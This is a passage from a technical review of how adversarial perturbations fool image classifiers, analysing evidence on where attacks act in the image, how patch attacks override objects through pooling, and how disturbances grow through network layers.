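These components did not match visual concepts. In one portrait, a single component covered the neck, the hair and other unrelated areas. This seems to count against the part description, in which an attack alters recognisable details. But the procedure fixes the final size of a component, so it could not capture both a small beak and a large wing at their natural sizes. Wang and colleagues also judged the match by eye, and in a figure caption they say only that components were "not always" aligned with concepts.

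They next counted how many components had more pixels on the object than on the background, with and without adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images so that it resists attacks.

| Images and training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, normal training | 63.8% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
| Birds, adversarial training | 80.8% | 78.6% | 84.9% |
| Everyday objects, normal training | 55.6% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
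| Everyday objects, adversarial training | 90.4% | 85.7% | 89.2% |

The figures for normal training, 56% to 69%, are hard to interpret because of the cropping. An oval object that touches all four sides of its box fills 79% of the box, and an irregular one usually fills less. Components scattered at random over such pictures could therefore fall mainly on the object in well over half of cases. The paper doesn't report how much of each picture the object covers.

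The effect of adversarial training is clearer, because the cropping applies to both kinds of network. The share on the object rose in all six comparisons, by 10 to 35 percentage points, so attacks on these more resistant networks do seem to depend more on the object.

### Promoting the target and suppressing the source

A region can help an attack by raising the target's logit or by lowering the source's. Xu and colleagues call these effects promotion and suppression. They divided an attacked image $x'$ into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation $\delta_i$ from one square at a time, and recorded

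$$d_{s,i}=Z(x'-\delta_i)_s-Z(x')_s,\qquad d_{t,i}=Z(x')_t-Z(x'-\delta_i)_t.$$

The first quantity is the amount by which the source's logit recovers, and the second is the amount by which the target's logit falls. (They replaced negative values with a small positive number.) The promotion-suppression ratio is

$$r_i=\log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{s,i}}.$$

A square is called promotion-dominated if its ratio is above 1, which means that its effect on the target is more than twice its effect on the source. It is suppression-dominated if the ratio is below $-1$, and balanced in between. For example, if removing the perturbation from a square raises the source's logit by 0.1 and lowers the target's by 0.3, the ratio is about 1.6 and the square mainly promotes the target.

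Removing the perturbation from one square at a time gives effects that may not add up to the attack's total effect, a problem the Shapley value was meant to avoid. In the earlier example of the mug's handle and background, the full attack raised the target's margin by 3. Removing the handle's perturbation lowers the margin by 3 and removing the background's lowers it by 2, so the two effects sum to 5. The measurements are still useful for comparing squares.

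Xu and colleagues also compared the size of the perturbation in each square with its combined effect on the two logits, using 5,000 attacked ImageNet images. Size and effect were more closely correlated for the Carlini-Wagner attack than for a sign-based one. This result again agrees with the linear example, and it is based on far more images than the overlap scores of Wang and colleagues.

They used class activation maps, which show how much each position contributes to a class's logit, to relate the squares to the picture's content. The suppression-dominated squares tended to lie where the original image's map for the source class was strong, while the promotion-dominated squares tended to lie where the attacked image's map for the target class was strong. When they attacked a photograph of a Japanese spaniel to make the network classify it as a bullfrog, the suppression was on the dog's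 face. Where the two maps overlapped, one change could both suppress the source class and promote the target class.

Part of this match is unavoidable because the target's map comes from the attacked image. A map of the target class on the unattacked image is more informative. Xu and colleagues show one for an image of a badger that the attack caused the classifier to label "computer". The region that already gave the most evidence for "computer" gave stronger evidence after the attack, but one example can't establish a general pattern.

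In a related count, Wang and colleagues found that between 32% and 63% of their components affected the source's logit more than the target's in normally trained networks. After adversarial training, the range was 48% to 83%, and the share rose in all six comparisons. They compared absolute changes, so the count could include components that raised the source's logit instead of lowering it. Still, the rise suggests that attacks on adversarially trained networks succeed more by weakening evidence for the true class. Such an attack can concentrate on an animal's face without making the face resemble anything else.

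### Attacks restricted to a few squares

If most squares of a perturbation matter little, an attack should be able to do without them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, built one that leaves as many squares as possible untouched. To the usual terms for success and overall size, it adds the penalty

$$\tau\sum_{G}\lVert\delta_G\rVert_2,$$

where $\delta_G$ is the perturbation in square $G$ and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on *squared* lengths becomes very weak as a change approaches zero, so it leaves many tiny changes behind. This penalty keeps the same pull however small the change becomes. At each round of the computation, the algorithm sets a square's change to exactly zero if its length is below a threshold, and shrinks it otherwise.

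They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs towards nine random targets each. The images contain about 268,000 colour values, and both attacks below succeeded every time.

| Target | Carlini-Wagner: values changed | Carlini-Wagner: $L_2$ size | Structured attack: values changed | Structured attack: $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 267,916 | 0.47 | 14,462 | 0.72 |
| Average | 263,140 | 0.68 | 52,328 | 1.06 |
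| Hardest | 265,212 | 0.85 | 80,722 | 1.35 |

The structured attack changed about a fifth of the values on average, but its $L_2$ size was about 56% larger. It needed many more squares for some targets than for others, changing 5% of the values for the easiest target and 30% for the hardest.

In their later study, Xu and colleagues found that the attack was even more concentrated. They discarded the least effective squares of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation and recomputed the attack on the rest. On a ResNet, this left 21,103 values, about 8% of the total. The attack still succeeded on every image, and its average $L_2$ size rose only from 0.70 to 0.73. In a linear scorer with equal weights, restricting the attack to 8% of the values would multiply the $L_2$ size by about 3.5. The network must therefore be much more sensitive in some places than in others.

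Recomputing the perturbation is essential. When Xu and colleagues simply erased the smallest changes from Carlini-Wagner perturbations, leaving as few values as in the structured attack, only 6.7% of the attacked images still fooled the network. The small, scattered changes were necessary for those perturbations, but a different perturbation could work without them. This limits what can be learned about attacks in general from a map of a single perturbation.

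Recent results for other selections of pixels are similar. In *DDSA* (2026), PGD kept a success rate above 98% when it could change only the 40% of pixels that an attribution method ranked highest. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a single gradient step within one region raised the attack's loss on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, by more in regions to which the model gave more weight before the attack. The paper also warns that if an attack repeatedly changes the same region, the others can still support the original content. This is a reason to spread the changes across regions even when a few are the most sensitive.

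### Penalising changes in the hidden layers

Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, found that the smallest perturbations that stop a network from recognizing an object, such as a bird, are spread across the image rather than confined to the object. They suspected that these perturbations exploit an instability in deep networks, where a carefully chosen small change can grow as it passes through the layers until it has a large effect on the output.

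To make this route expensive, they minimised

$$\big(M(x')-T\big)^2+\lambda'\sum_{l}\lVert h^{(l)}(x')-h^{(l)}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2.$$

$M$ is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and $T$ is a negative number, so the first term pushes the image into another class. The new middle term penalises changes to the activations $h^{(l)}$ in a chosen set of layers, and the last term keeps the pixel changes small. As Elliott and colleagues included more and higher layers of a VGG-19 network, the perturbation became more compact and fitted the object better, though people still couldn't see it.

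The difference looks larger in the pictures than in the measurements. For one comparison, Elliott and colleagues chose images in which the ordinary perturbation missed the object. Across 2,000 ImageNet photographs, boxes drawn from blurred perturbation maps located the object 54% of the time without the penalty and 57% with it. The centre blob mentioned earlier, which ignores the image, scored 52.5% on ImageNet, though in a separate evaluation.

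A second test asked only whether the map's highest point lay on the object.

| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Perturbation without the penalty | 81.2% | 62.9% |
| Perturbation with the penalty | 85.1% | 69.0% |

The difficult images contain small objects and a distracting second class. Even without the penalty, the perturbation pointed to the object much more often than the centre did. So a minimal perturbation can extend across the whole image and still be strongest on the object. The penalty sharpens this tendency, but most of it was there already. (These attacks did not aim at a chosen class, so they can't show how the target affects the location.)

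An argument about a similar distance, LPIPS, suggests that such a penalty should have the opposite effect. LPIPS compares normalised activations in a pre-trained network. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, reason that these activations respond mainly to the object, so changes to the background add little to the distance, and an attack that must keep the distance small will shift to the background.

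The penalty may push the perturbation off the object by discouraging changes to the object's features, but the attack must also change the evidence for the class, and much of that evidence is on the object. Which effect is stronger may depend on the layers, the normalisation and the strength of the penalty. A penalised perturbation is a different kind of attack from ordinary PGD, so its close fit to an object is not evidence that ordinary PGD acts in the same place.

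### Does the attack follow parts of the object?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, found that attacks on a few pixels of the object are far more effective than attacks on a few pixels of the background. But this would be true under almost any account of how attacks work. The network takes much of its evidence from the object, so changes there can remove a lot of support for the source class even if no part of the object resembles the target.

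An attack doesn't always need to change the object, either. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) ran PGD only on pixels outside a box around the object. On all nine photographs tried, the correct class dropped out of the network's top ten predictions. The sample is small and the attack was untargeted, but the result counts against any general claim that an attack needs a suitably shaped part of the object to work on.

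Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that location depends on the target. When they changed the target for the spaniel photograph from "acoustic guitar" to "desktop computer", the promotion-dominated squares moved. In another photograph, of a hamster and a cup, an attack from "hamster" to "cup" suppressed the hamster and promoted the cup. The attack strengthened something that looked like the target, as the part description predicts. But this case is much easier than a mug with one pointed detail, because the picture contained a whole cup.

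Xu and colleagues' structured attack also produced patterns that look meaningful. When it made the network label a photograph of an ostrich as a unicycle, they thought the changed squares followed the shape of a unicycle's frame, but they were judging a blocky pattern and knew the target. They also report that the structured perturbations matched class activation maps better than Carlini-Wagner perturbations did, with an average score of 0.77 against 0.65 over 500 images. The score is the $L_2$ size of the perturbation inside the map's strongest region divided by the $L_2$ size of the whole perturbation. If that region covers 30% of the image, as in their later study, a perfectly even perturbation would already score $\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.55$.

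Grouping pixels can itself move an attack onto the object. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) describes an algorithm that can limit either the number of changed groups or the number of changed pixels. With the group limit, the perturbations generally covered the areas most distinctive for the original class, while with the pixel limit the algorithm sometimes found more effective pixels away from the object. Each square group is chosen for the combined effect of all its pixels, which favours areas where sensitive pixels are close together.

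Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, found another sign that an attack can use the object without following its details. They compared heatmaps for small CIFAR-10 images before and after attacks. After a PGD attack, the heatmap for the wrong label highlighted roughly the same region as the heatmap for the correct label had before it. Attacks that changed only a few pixels tended to move the highlighted region towards or away from those pixels. Kotyan and Vargas judged this by eye, and heatmaps of such small images can't separate an object's parts.

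The grid used by Wang and colleagues has a similar limitation. On a 224-by-224 image, each of its 64 squares is 28 pixels wide, so a bird's eye and beak can easily share one. A finer test is possible because the bird dataset they used also records the positions of 15 body parts. An experimenter could shield the beak, the tail or an equally large patch of plumage, attack the same bird towards several targets, and check whether shielding the same region hinders the attack most for every target.

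## How changes in a few regions add up to a wrong label

Attacks that change only a small part of an image often succeed, partly because the last steps of most modern classifiers average the evidence over all grid positions. These steps don't limit how much any one position can contribute, so a few positions with strong evidence for the target class can outweigh many with moderate evidence for the source class.

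### How many positions an attack must change

As shown earlier, the image's logit for each class is the mean of the logits at the grid positions. The source class's lead over the target is therefore a mean as well. If $m_i$ is the difference between the two logits at position $i$, then

$$z_s-z_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i.$$

Take a 7-by-7 grid in which the source leads by 2 at every position. An attack changes $k$ positions so that the target leads by 10 there, and leaves the rest alone. The source's lead for the image becomes

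$$\frac{2(49-k)-10k}{49}=\frac{98-12k}{49}.$$

The source class still leads by 0.04 when 8 positions have changed. Changing a ninth puts the target class ahead by 0.2 and flips the label, even though the source class still leads at the other 40 positions.

More generally, if the source leads by $a$ at the unchanged positions and the target leads by $b$ at the changed ones, the attack must change more than $a/(a+b)$ of the grid. For $a=2$:

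| Target's lead at each changed position | Positions needed, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 97 | 1 |

If the network took a majority vote between the two classes instead of averaging, the attack would have to put the target ahead at 25 positions, no matter how large its lead was at each one.

The changes in the lead must add up to more than 98 across the grid. An attack can reach that total with changes of 12 at each of 9 positions, or of slightly more than 2 at all 49. Whether the concentrated attack or the spread-out one is easier depends on how strongly the logits at each position respond to small pixel changes, which the formula does not include.

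With more than two classes, the network can output the target even if the target doesn't have the highest logit at any position. Suppose the logits of the source, the target and a third class are 10, 6 and 0 at half of the positions, and 0, 6 and 10 at the other half. The averages are 5, 6 and 5, so the network outputs the target.

### The sombrero attack

In the sombrero illustration described earlier, Karjauv (June 2026) found that a PGD attack flipped grid positions to "sombrero" until they outweighed the correct ones. Any successful attack must shift the average, but here the change was also uneven enough to flip some positions and not others. The illustration covers only one image and one target.

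A map of top classes also doesn't show how large each lead is. If the source's lead at one position drops from 5 to 0.1, the map doesn't change, but the image's lead moves by 0.1 towards the target. Forty such positions would move it by 4.

Karjauv suggests that these maps could help isolate the local perturbations behind an attack. This is doubtful for ordinary PGD, because the responsible pixels may be far from the positions that flipped.

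### Why a grid position is not a separate patch

Karjauv treats the grid positions as independent pieces of evidence but calls this a working assumption. The assumption is doubtful for a ResNet-50 because each position can respond to most or all of the image. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives the receptive field of the network's final positions as 483 by 483 pixels, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. Even a position in one corner can respond to pixels in the opposite corner, although a pixel's influence falls off steeply with distance from the centre of the field.

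In one of Karjauv's occlusion tests, ResNet-50 gave "spider web" at positions on the web in a photograph of a garden spider. When a mask covered the spider, some of these positions switched to "garden spider". The mask itself seems to have caused the switch at positions next to it, because the same positions gave "spider web" after an image generator had removed the spider and filled in the web. Adding the mask to that picture again switched some of them to "garden spider". This is evidence against the explanation that the network uses the web as a clue when the spider is missing, but it remains unclear why the mask has this effect.

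Vision transformers mix information across the image much more freely. In an attention layer, each patch's vector takes in a weighted average of vectors from all the patches, and the weights depend on the patches' contents. This is why covering the object in Karjauv's tests removed much of the correct-class evidence from the background in the two transformer-type classifiers. In ResNet-50, the share of images with such evidence fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%.

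In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) applied a transformer's output layer to one patch's final vector at a time. The full model classified 84.2% of ImageNet images correctly, and single patches gave the right class 75.75% of the time on average, counting patches that contained none of the object. The vectors carried fairly local information until the last layer, which spread nearly the same information to all of them.

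That network read its label from a summary vector rather than from an average. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared the two designs and found that training with global average pooling makes the higher layers less local. So the transformers for which the pooling formula holds exactly may be those whose positions are least tied to their own patches. If nine positions switch to the target in such a transformer, the attack may have changed nine places or only one.

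### Classifying from small patches

Researchers can also build a network in which each position depends only on a small patch of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* by replacing most of the 3-by-3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring positions. The resulting "BagNets" have receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A BagNet computes class logits for every patch and averages them, ignoring where the patches are.

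Simply adding up evidence from 33-pixel patches placed the correct class among the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches, this fell to 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning for images in 2012.

Brendel and Bethge then asked whether ordinary networks add up evidence in a similar way. They masked separated patches of an image one at a time, summed the effects on the logit, and compared the sum with the effect of masking all the patches together. In VGG-16, the two values agreed well when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks, the patches interacted more, so their separate effects did not simply add up.

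Later tests give less support to their broader suggestion that many networks work at least partly like a BagNet. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid, but it lost most of its accuracy in the 6-by-6 test described earlier, where the tiles are about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet can classify images using patches smaller than that. The ResNet-50 apparently depends on somewhat larger spatial arrangements, though shuffling also creates artificial edges that may confuse it. In the 6-by-6 test, a vision transformer trained on images with captions did as well as people.

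In another test, Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit with 1 if it exceeded a cut-off and 0 if it did not. For some cut-offs, top-five accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original, so the size of the logits contributed little to accuracy on ordinary images. Size matters for attacks because it lets a few positions outweigh many.

### Patches that override an unchanged object

An adversarial patch visibly adds strong evidence for the wrong class in one part of an image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and VGG-16 classified the image as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the network classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

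To compute a patch $p$ for target class $t$, they maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,r}\big[\log \Pr\big(t \mid A(p,x,l,r)\big)\big],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a rotation and rescaling $r$. The average runs over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch can't rely on anything in a particular scene. Brown and colleagues think it works because ImageNet training allows only one correct label per picture. The network must learn to pick out the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object.

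In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) caused wrong labels by changing a square that covered only 2% of the image, near a corner and away from the main object. When they computed the square for one image and one location, the target class came first in 91% of attempts. However, shifting the square by one pixel brought back the original label, and its pixel values could fall outside the range possible in a real image. Squares that used only valid values and had to work on many images still put the target first in 74.1% of attempts.

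Xiang and colleagues looked at the grid positions under this kind of attack. They placed a patch covering 3% of the pixels in each image and recorded how often ResNet-50 gave the wrong class, both at single positions and for the whole image. (ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten classes.)

| Dataset | Wrong positions, no patch | Wrong positions, with patch | Wrong images, with patch |
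|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, nearly 44% of the positions still gave the correct class, yet the network mislabelled almost every image. Xiang and colleagues also found extremely large logits for the wrong class, as expected from the grid example. However, that example is considerably idealised, because it gives the source class a uniform lead of 2, while in the ImageNet row most positions were wrong before any attack.

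The table also shows that a patch covering 3% of the pixels corrupts an additional 24% to 41% of the positions. It affects these positions because it lies within their receptive fields. Such an attack leaves the banana's pixels unchanged but may alter the late activations over the banana.

Smaller receptive fields limit this reach, but a patch can still change the label. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a 224-pixel image and touches about 5% of the 17-pixel windows. If the source class leads by 2 in the other windows, the target class needs a lead of about 36 in the touched windows to have the higher average. Xiang and colleagues therefore combine small receptive fields with a step that detects and discards positions with abnormally strong evidence.

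In an attention layer, an attacker can also raise a patch's weight by changing its contents, whereas average pooling fixes each position's weight at $1/N$. If 196 patches have equal scores, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. Raising one patch's score by 5 raises its weight to about 43%, since $e^5/(e^5+195)\approx0.43$. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes patch attacks on transformers as hijacking attention in this way.

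*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compared a transformer, DeiT-small, with a ResNet-50 of similar size trained in the same way. Changing one 16-by-16 patch, half a percent of the image, fooled the transformer 61.5% of the time and the ResNet 30.6%. With two patches, the figures were 95.4% and 59.3%. The attack was untargeted and could set the pixels to any valid value. Ordinary corruption, such as noise or blur, affected the ResNet more. With 32 corrupted patches, the transformer failed on 1.8% of images and the ResNet on 3.7%. The transformer gave little attention to the corrupted patches, but its attention shifted towards the adversarial ones.

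In the convolutional networks, location also mattered, and the attack worked best near the centre of the image, where the object usually is. The attack worked about equally well everywhere in the transformers.

### Ordinary attacks and resemblance to the target

Xu and colleagues got an attack to succeed by changing about 8% of the colour values, but they had to select the squares and recompute the perturbation. Their result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary attack, which may change every pixel slightly, works through a few regions.

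Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, give some reason to expect a wider disturbance. They compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 before and after PGD with a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 256. On the clean images, activity was mainly in regions with meaningful content, such as a digital clock. After the attack, it also appeared across regions with no relevant content. They showed selected examples and acknowledged that this noise is hard to quantify. A disturbance in a middle layer may have little effect on the final logits, so their pictures don't contradict Karjauv's.

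An attack built around one visible region may also extend outside it. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) keeps the picture's subject intact and puts the attack in a separate "carrier" region. Painting the visible carrier white lowered the target's logit in 98.3% of 1,163 images. But it removed the target label in only 52.8% of the 1,130 images where the attack had succeeded. In the others, the rest of the picture was enough to keep the target as the top prediction.

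The pooling formula also does not require the changed regions to look like the target. The target's lead of 10 in the grid example could come from a beak-like shape, as *HINT* proposes for some images, or from a pattern that means nothing to a person. Even without an attack, the patches that gave BagNets the strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold up the fish. An attack towards "tench" could raise the logit by strengthening something finger-like.

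Brown and colleagues compared their computed patches with a picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same range of sizes. The picture was much less effective, so resembling a toaster is not enough to explain why the patches work. However, many of the squares that Karmon and colleagues computed to work across images did look like miniature versions of the target, with fur, eyes or its rough outline.

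## What changes from layer to layer

An ordinary perturbation must pass through every earlier layer before it reaches the pooling step, which can only average the activations it receives. Mikriukov and colleagues followed perturbations through the layers of five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They took 50 images from each of eight classes (taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana) and attacked each image towards each of the other seven classes. They used three attack methods (PGD, the closely related basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack), which gave 42,000 attacked images across the five networks. They also pasted ready-made adversarial patches for "banana" onto all 400 original images. The paper does not state the size limit of the attacks.

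### How the disturbance grows

The decline in cosine similarity described earlier, measured at four depths in each network, sped up towards the output. This "snowball effect", as the paper calls it, was strongest in the deeper networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack disturbed the activations less than PGD did. The patches disturbed the early layers about as much as PGD did, but their effect in the late layers was close to that of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

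Cosine similarity depends on the angle between activation vectors and ignores their length. If an attack doubled every activation in a layer, the similarity would stay at 1, although the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked activations would be large. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) measured both the distance and the angle in five other convolutional networks. The Euclidean distance per activation stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped in the final fully connected layer. The angle grew gradually in three of the networks, but rose, fell and rose again in Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201.

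Many of the attacks failed, which makes the averages harder to interpret. The five networks gave the correct label between 91% and 99% of the time on the images with the weakest attacks, and between 28% and 35% of the time on those with the strongest.

Reducing the perturbation in the pixels doesn't reliably stop it from growing in later layers. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) tested a denoising network that removed 55% of the mean squared difference between the attacked and original images, but Inception-ResNet V2's accuracy rose only from 27% to 45%, compared with 82% on clean images. The paper therefore trains a denoiser to restore the classifier's late activations or outputs instead of the pixels.

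Does a harmless change to an image grow in the same way? Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared untargeted attacks with random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. Let $d_k$ be the mean squared change per activation at layer $k$. They measured the growth at each step as

$$A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k},$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. A step can have a large ratio simply because its outputs are larger numbers, so they set a separate bound for each step: the average ratio under the harmless changes plus three standard deviations. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, at least one step exceeded its bound for 87.5% of the attacked images and 3.6% of the harmlessly changed ones.

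Crops and flips make large changes to many pixels at the input, which leaves less room for growth, so noise is the fairer comparison. In a related test, Yun and colleagues set the threshold from noise alone and scored images by combining the largest growth ratio with the instability of the output. The test still flagged 79.8% of attacked images, compared with 5% of noisy ones.

They also found that the largest ratio made up, on average, 70% of the sum of all the ratios, and concluded that the growth happens mainly at a few steps. But growth multiplies from step to step, so adding the ratios exaggerates the share of the largest. If a perturbation doubles at each of six steps and grows twentyfold at a seventh, the seventh step accounts for $20/32$, or 63%, of the sum, even though the six doublings together multiply the perturbation by 64.

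The place where the largest ratio most often occurred is more informative:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | From the last hidden layer to the logits | From the last hidden layer to the logits |
| CIFAR-100 | Into the last residual stage | Into the last convolutional stage |
| ImageNet | Into the last residual stage | From the pixels into the first stage |

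The changes an attack causes often grow towards the output, but not always. Robustness seems to limit this growth. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025), attacks changed the activations of a standard model more than those of a more robust one, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The size of the perturbation also matters. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), attacked images lay further from clean ones in two-dimensional maps of a digit classifier's last hidden layer as the limit on perturbation size rose, most visibly for the digits 0, 2 and 6.

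### Concepts before and after an attack

A falling similarity score doesn't reveal what has changed. To find out, Mikriukov and colleagues split the activations of a late layer into a small number of recurring patterns, using non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the activation vectors from every position of every image into one large table $A$, with a row per position and a column per channel, and looked for two smaller tables such that

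$$A\approx WM,\qquad W\ge 0,\; M\ge 0.$$

Each row of $M$ is a direction in activation space, called a concept, and $W$ gives the strength of each concept at each position. Because no entry is negative, the concepts add together and cannot cancel. The method does not name the concepts, so a person has to look at the image regions where a concept is strongest and decide what it stands for, such as a windshield.

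One study extracted concepts from clean and attacked images and matched them by how much the image areas they marked overlapped. In one example, ResNet-18 labelled fire trucks "taxi" after an attack. The concept named "cabin bottom" dropped from first to third in importance under both the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the windshield concept marked different areas in some images. The basic iterative method also produced a concept that had no good match among the originals and that the researchers could not interpret. After the Carlini-Wagner attack, every concept had a counterpart, and the importance scores before and after it had a correlation of 0.76.

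Across all five networks, the basic iterative method and PGD changed similar numbers of concepts, and the Carlini-Wagner attack changed the fewest. In rare cases, no concept changed enough to be counted, even though the network mislabeled the image.

So a late layer can keep many of its concepts while the label changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attack converts the whole object into the target. But the fire truck example is weak evidence for this, because taxis also have windshields and cabins. Attacking fire trucks towards "banana" would be a better test.

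The comparison also needs a baseline from two different sets of clean fire truck images. Matrix factorisation has no unique solution, and concepts from two such sets might also differ in rank and in the areas they mark. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the reshuffling comes from the attack. Matching concepts by area would also miss an attack that replaced one direction with another at the same place, because the two would count as the same concept.

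### The hidden perturbation and its components

A more direct approach is to study the change itself. If $h_l(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ for image $x$, the hidden perturbation is

$$\tilde\delta=h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x).$$

It has one vector per grid position, with one entry per channel. Mikriukov and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these vectors. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. There are as many components as channels, and if the variation were spread evenly, half of the components would account for half of the variance.

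They found a much less even spread. The table gives the percentage of components needed to hold 50% and 90% of the variance.

| Network (channels) | PGD: 50% / 90% | Carlini-Wagner: 50% / 90% | Patch: 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (512) | 8.6 / 53.3 | 6.5 / 47.4 | 0.4 / 19.6 |
| SqueezeNet (512) | 8.9 / 53.3 | 9.4 / 53.9 | 0.9 / 25.8 |
| MobileNetV3 (960) | 3.8 / 35.7 | 2.3 / 26.5 | 0.7 / 17.9 |
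| ResNet-18 (512) | 11.5 / 58.3 | 10.4 / 52.8 | 1.1 / 32.1 |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 2.7 / 23.7 | 1.3 / 12.1 | 0.3 / 7.6 |

They conclude that an attack consists of a few meaningful directions. The numbers fit this only for the first half of the variance. Under PGD in ResNet-50, about 55 components hold 50% of it, but 90% takes about 485. A few strong changes and several hundred weaker ones are present together, so the table doesn't decide between a change to a few features and a change to many. (The patches need the fewest components, which is unsurprising because they added similar content to every image.)

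Clean activations can also be unevenly spread. In vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, activations had 384 dimensions, but between 6 and 29 components held 95% of the variance. The concentration in the table may therefore come more from the networks than from the attacks. Separating the two would require running the same analysis on clean activations and on the changes that random noise causes.

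A component can also account for much of the variance without affecting the target class's score, if it lies at right angles to the weights used to compute that score.

### Moving clean activations along one component

Mikriukov and colleagues tested influence directly. They extracted three directions from the hidden perturbations, this time with non-negative matrix factorisation, and scaled each to length 1. For a direction $m$, they took the part of the perturbation that points along $m$ and added it gradually to the clean activations:

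$$\tilde x+\gamma\,(\tilde\delta\cdot m)\,m.$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the clean activation, and $\gamma=1$ adds as much of $m$ as the attack did. They passed the result through the rest of the network and recorded the probabilities of the source and target classes. For comparison, they did the same with the whole perturbation, $\tilde x+\gamma\tilde\delta$.

In attacks from "pickup truck" to "banana", moving along one or more of the three directions raised the probability of "banana" and lowered that of "pickup truck" enough to count as a successful attack. The probabilities changed more slowly than with the whole perturbation. The third direction usually strengthened the original class. Mikriukov and colleagues report the same pattern for the other pairs of classes, and a weaker one for principal components. They conclude that moving along the most prominent component or components can replace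 the attack.

This is a real intervention and therefore better evidence than a heatmap. In ResNet-50, however, part of the result had to occur. They took the activations from the network's last block, after which the network only averages them and applies the class weights. Let $w$ be the target's weights minus the source's, and $\bar\delta$ the average of the hidden perturbation over all positions. The whole attack changes the target's lead by $w\cdot\bar\delta$. Adding a single direction changes it by

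$$\gamma\,(m\cdot\bar\delta)(m\cdot w).$$

For a complete set of orthogonal directions, these changes at $\gamma=1$ add up to $w\cdot\bar\delta$. A successful attack makes that sum positive, so at least one direction must raise the target relative to the source. With a large enough $\gamma$, that direction alone will put the target ahead. The same built-in resemblance near the output weakened the evidence from bird classifiers. The argument holds only loosely for three directions from matrix factorisation, which are not a complete orthogonal set. The algebra also doesn't guarantee that one of the three *main* directions would work, or that it would do so at a moderate $\gamma$.

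A second problem is that the factorisation accepts no negative numbers, so Mikriukov and colleagues set every decrease in activation to zero before extracting the directions. They acknowledge that this loses information and suggest it as a reason why one direction tends to favour the original class.

The loss can also change the explanation of an attack. Suppose channel A counts towards "taxi" and channel B towards "fire truck", each with weight 1, and "fire truck" leads by 4. An attack raises A by 2 and lowers B by 3, which puts "taxi" ahead by 1. The factorisation captures only the increase in A. Adding that increase at $\gamma=1$ leaves "fire truck" 2 ahead, but the label changes once $\gamma$ passes 2. Three fifths of the attack's effect came from weakening the evidence for a fire truck, yet the changed label could suggest that the attack works by adding taxi features. Suppression on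 this scale is realistic, because many of the perturbation components that Wang and colleagues studied acted mainly on the source class's logit.

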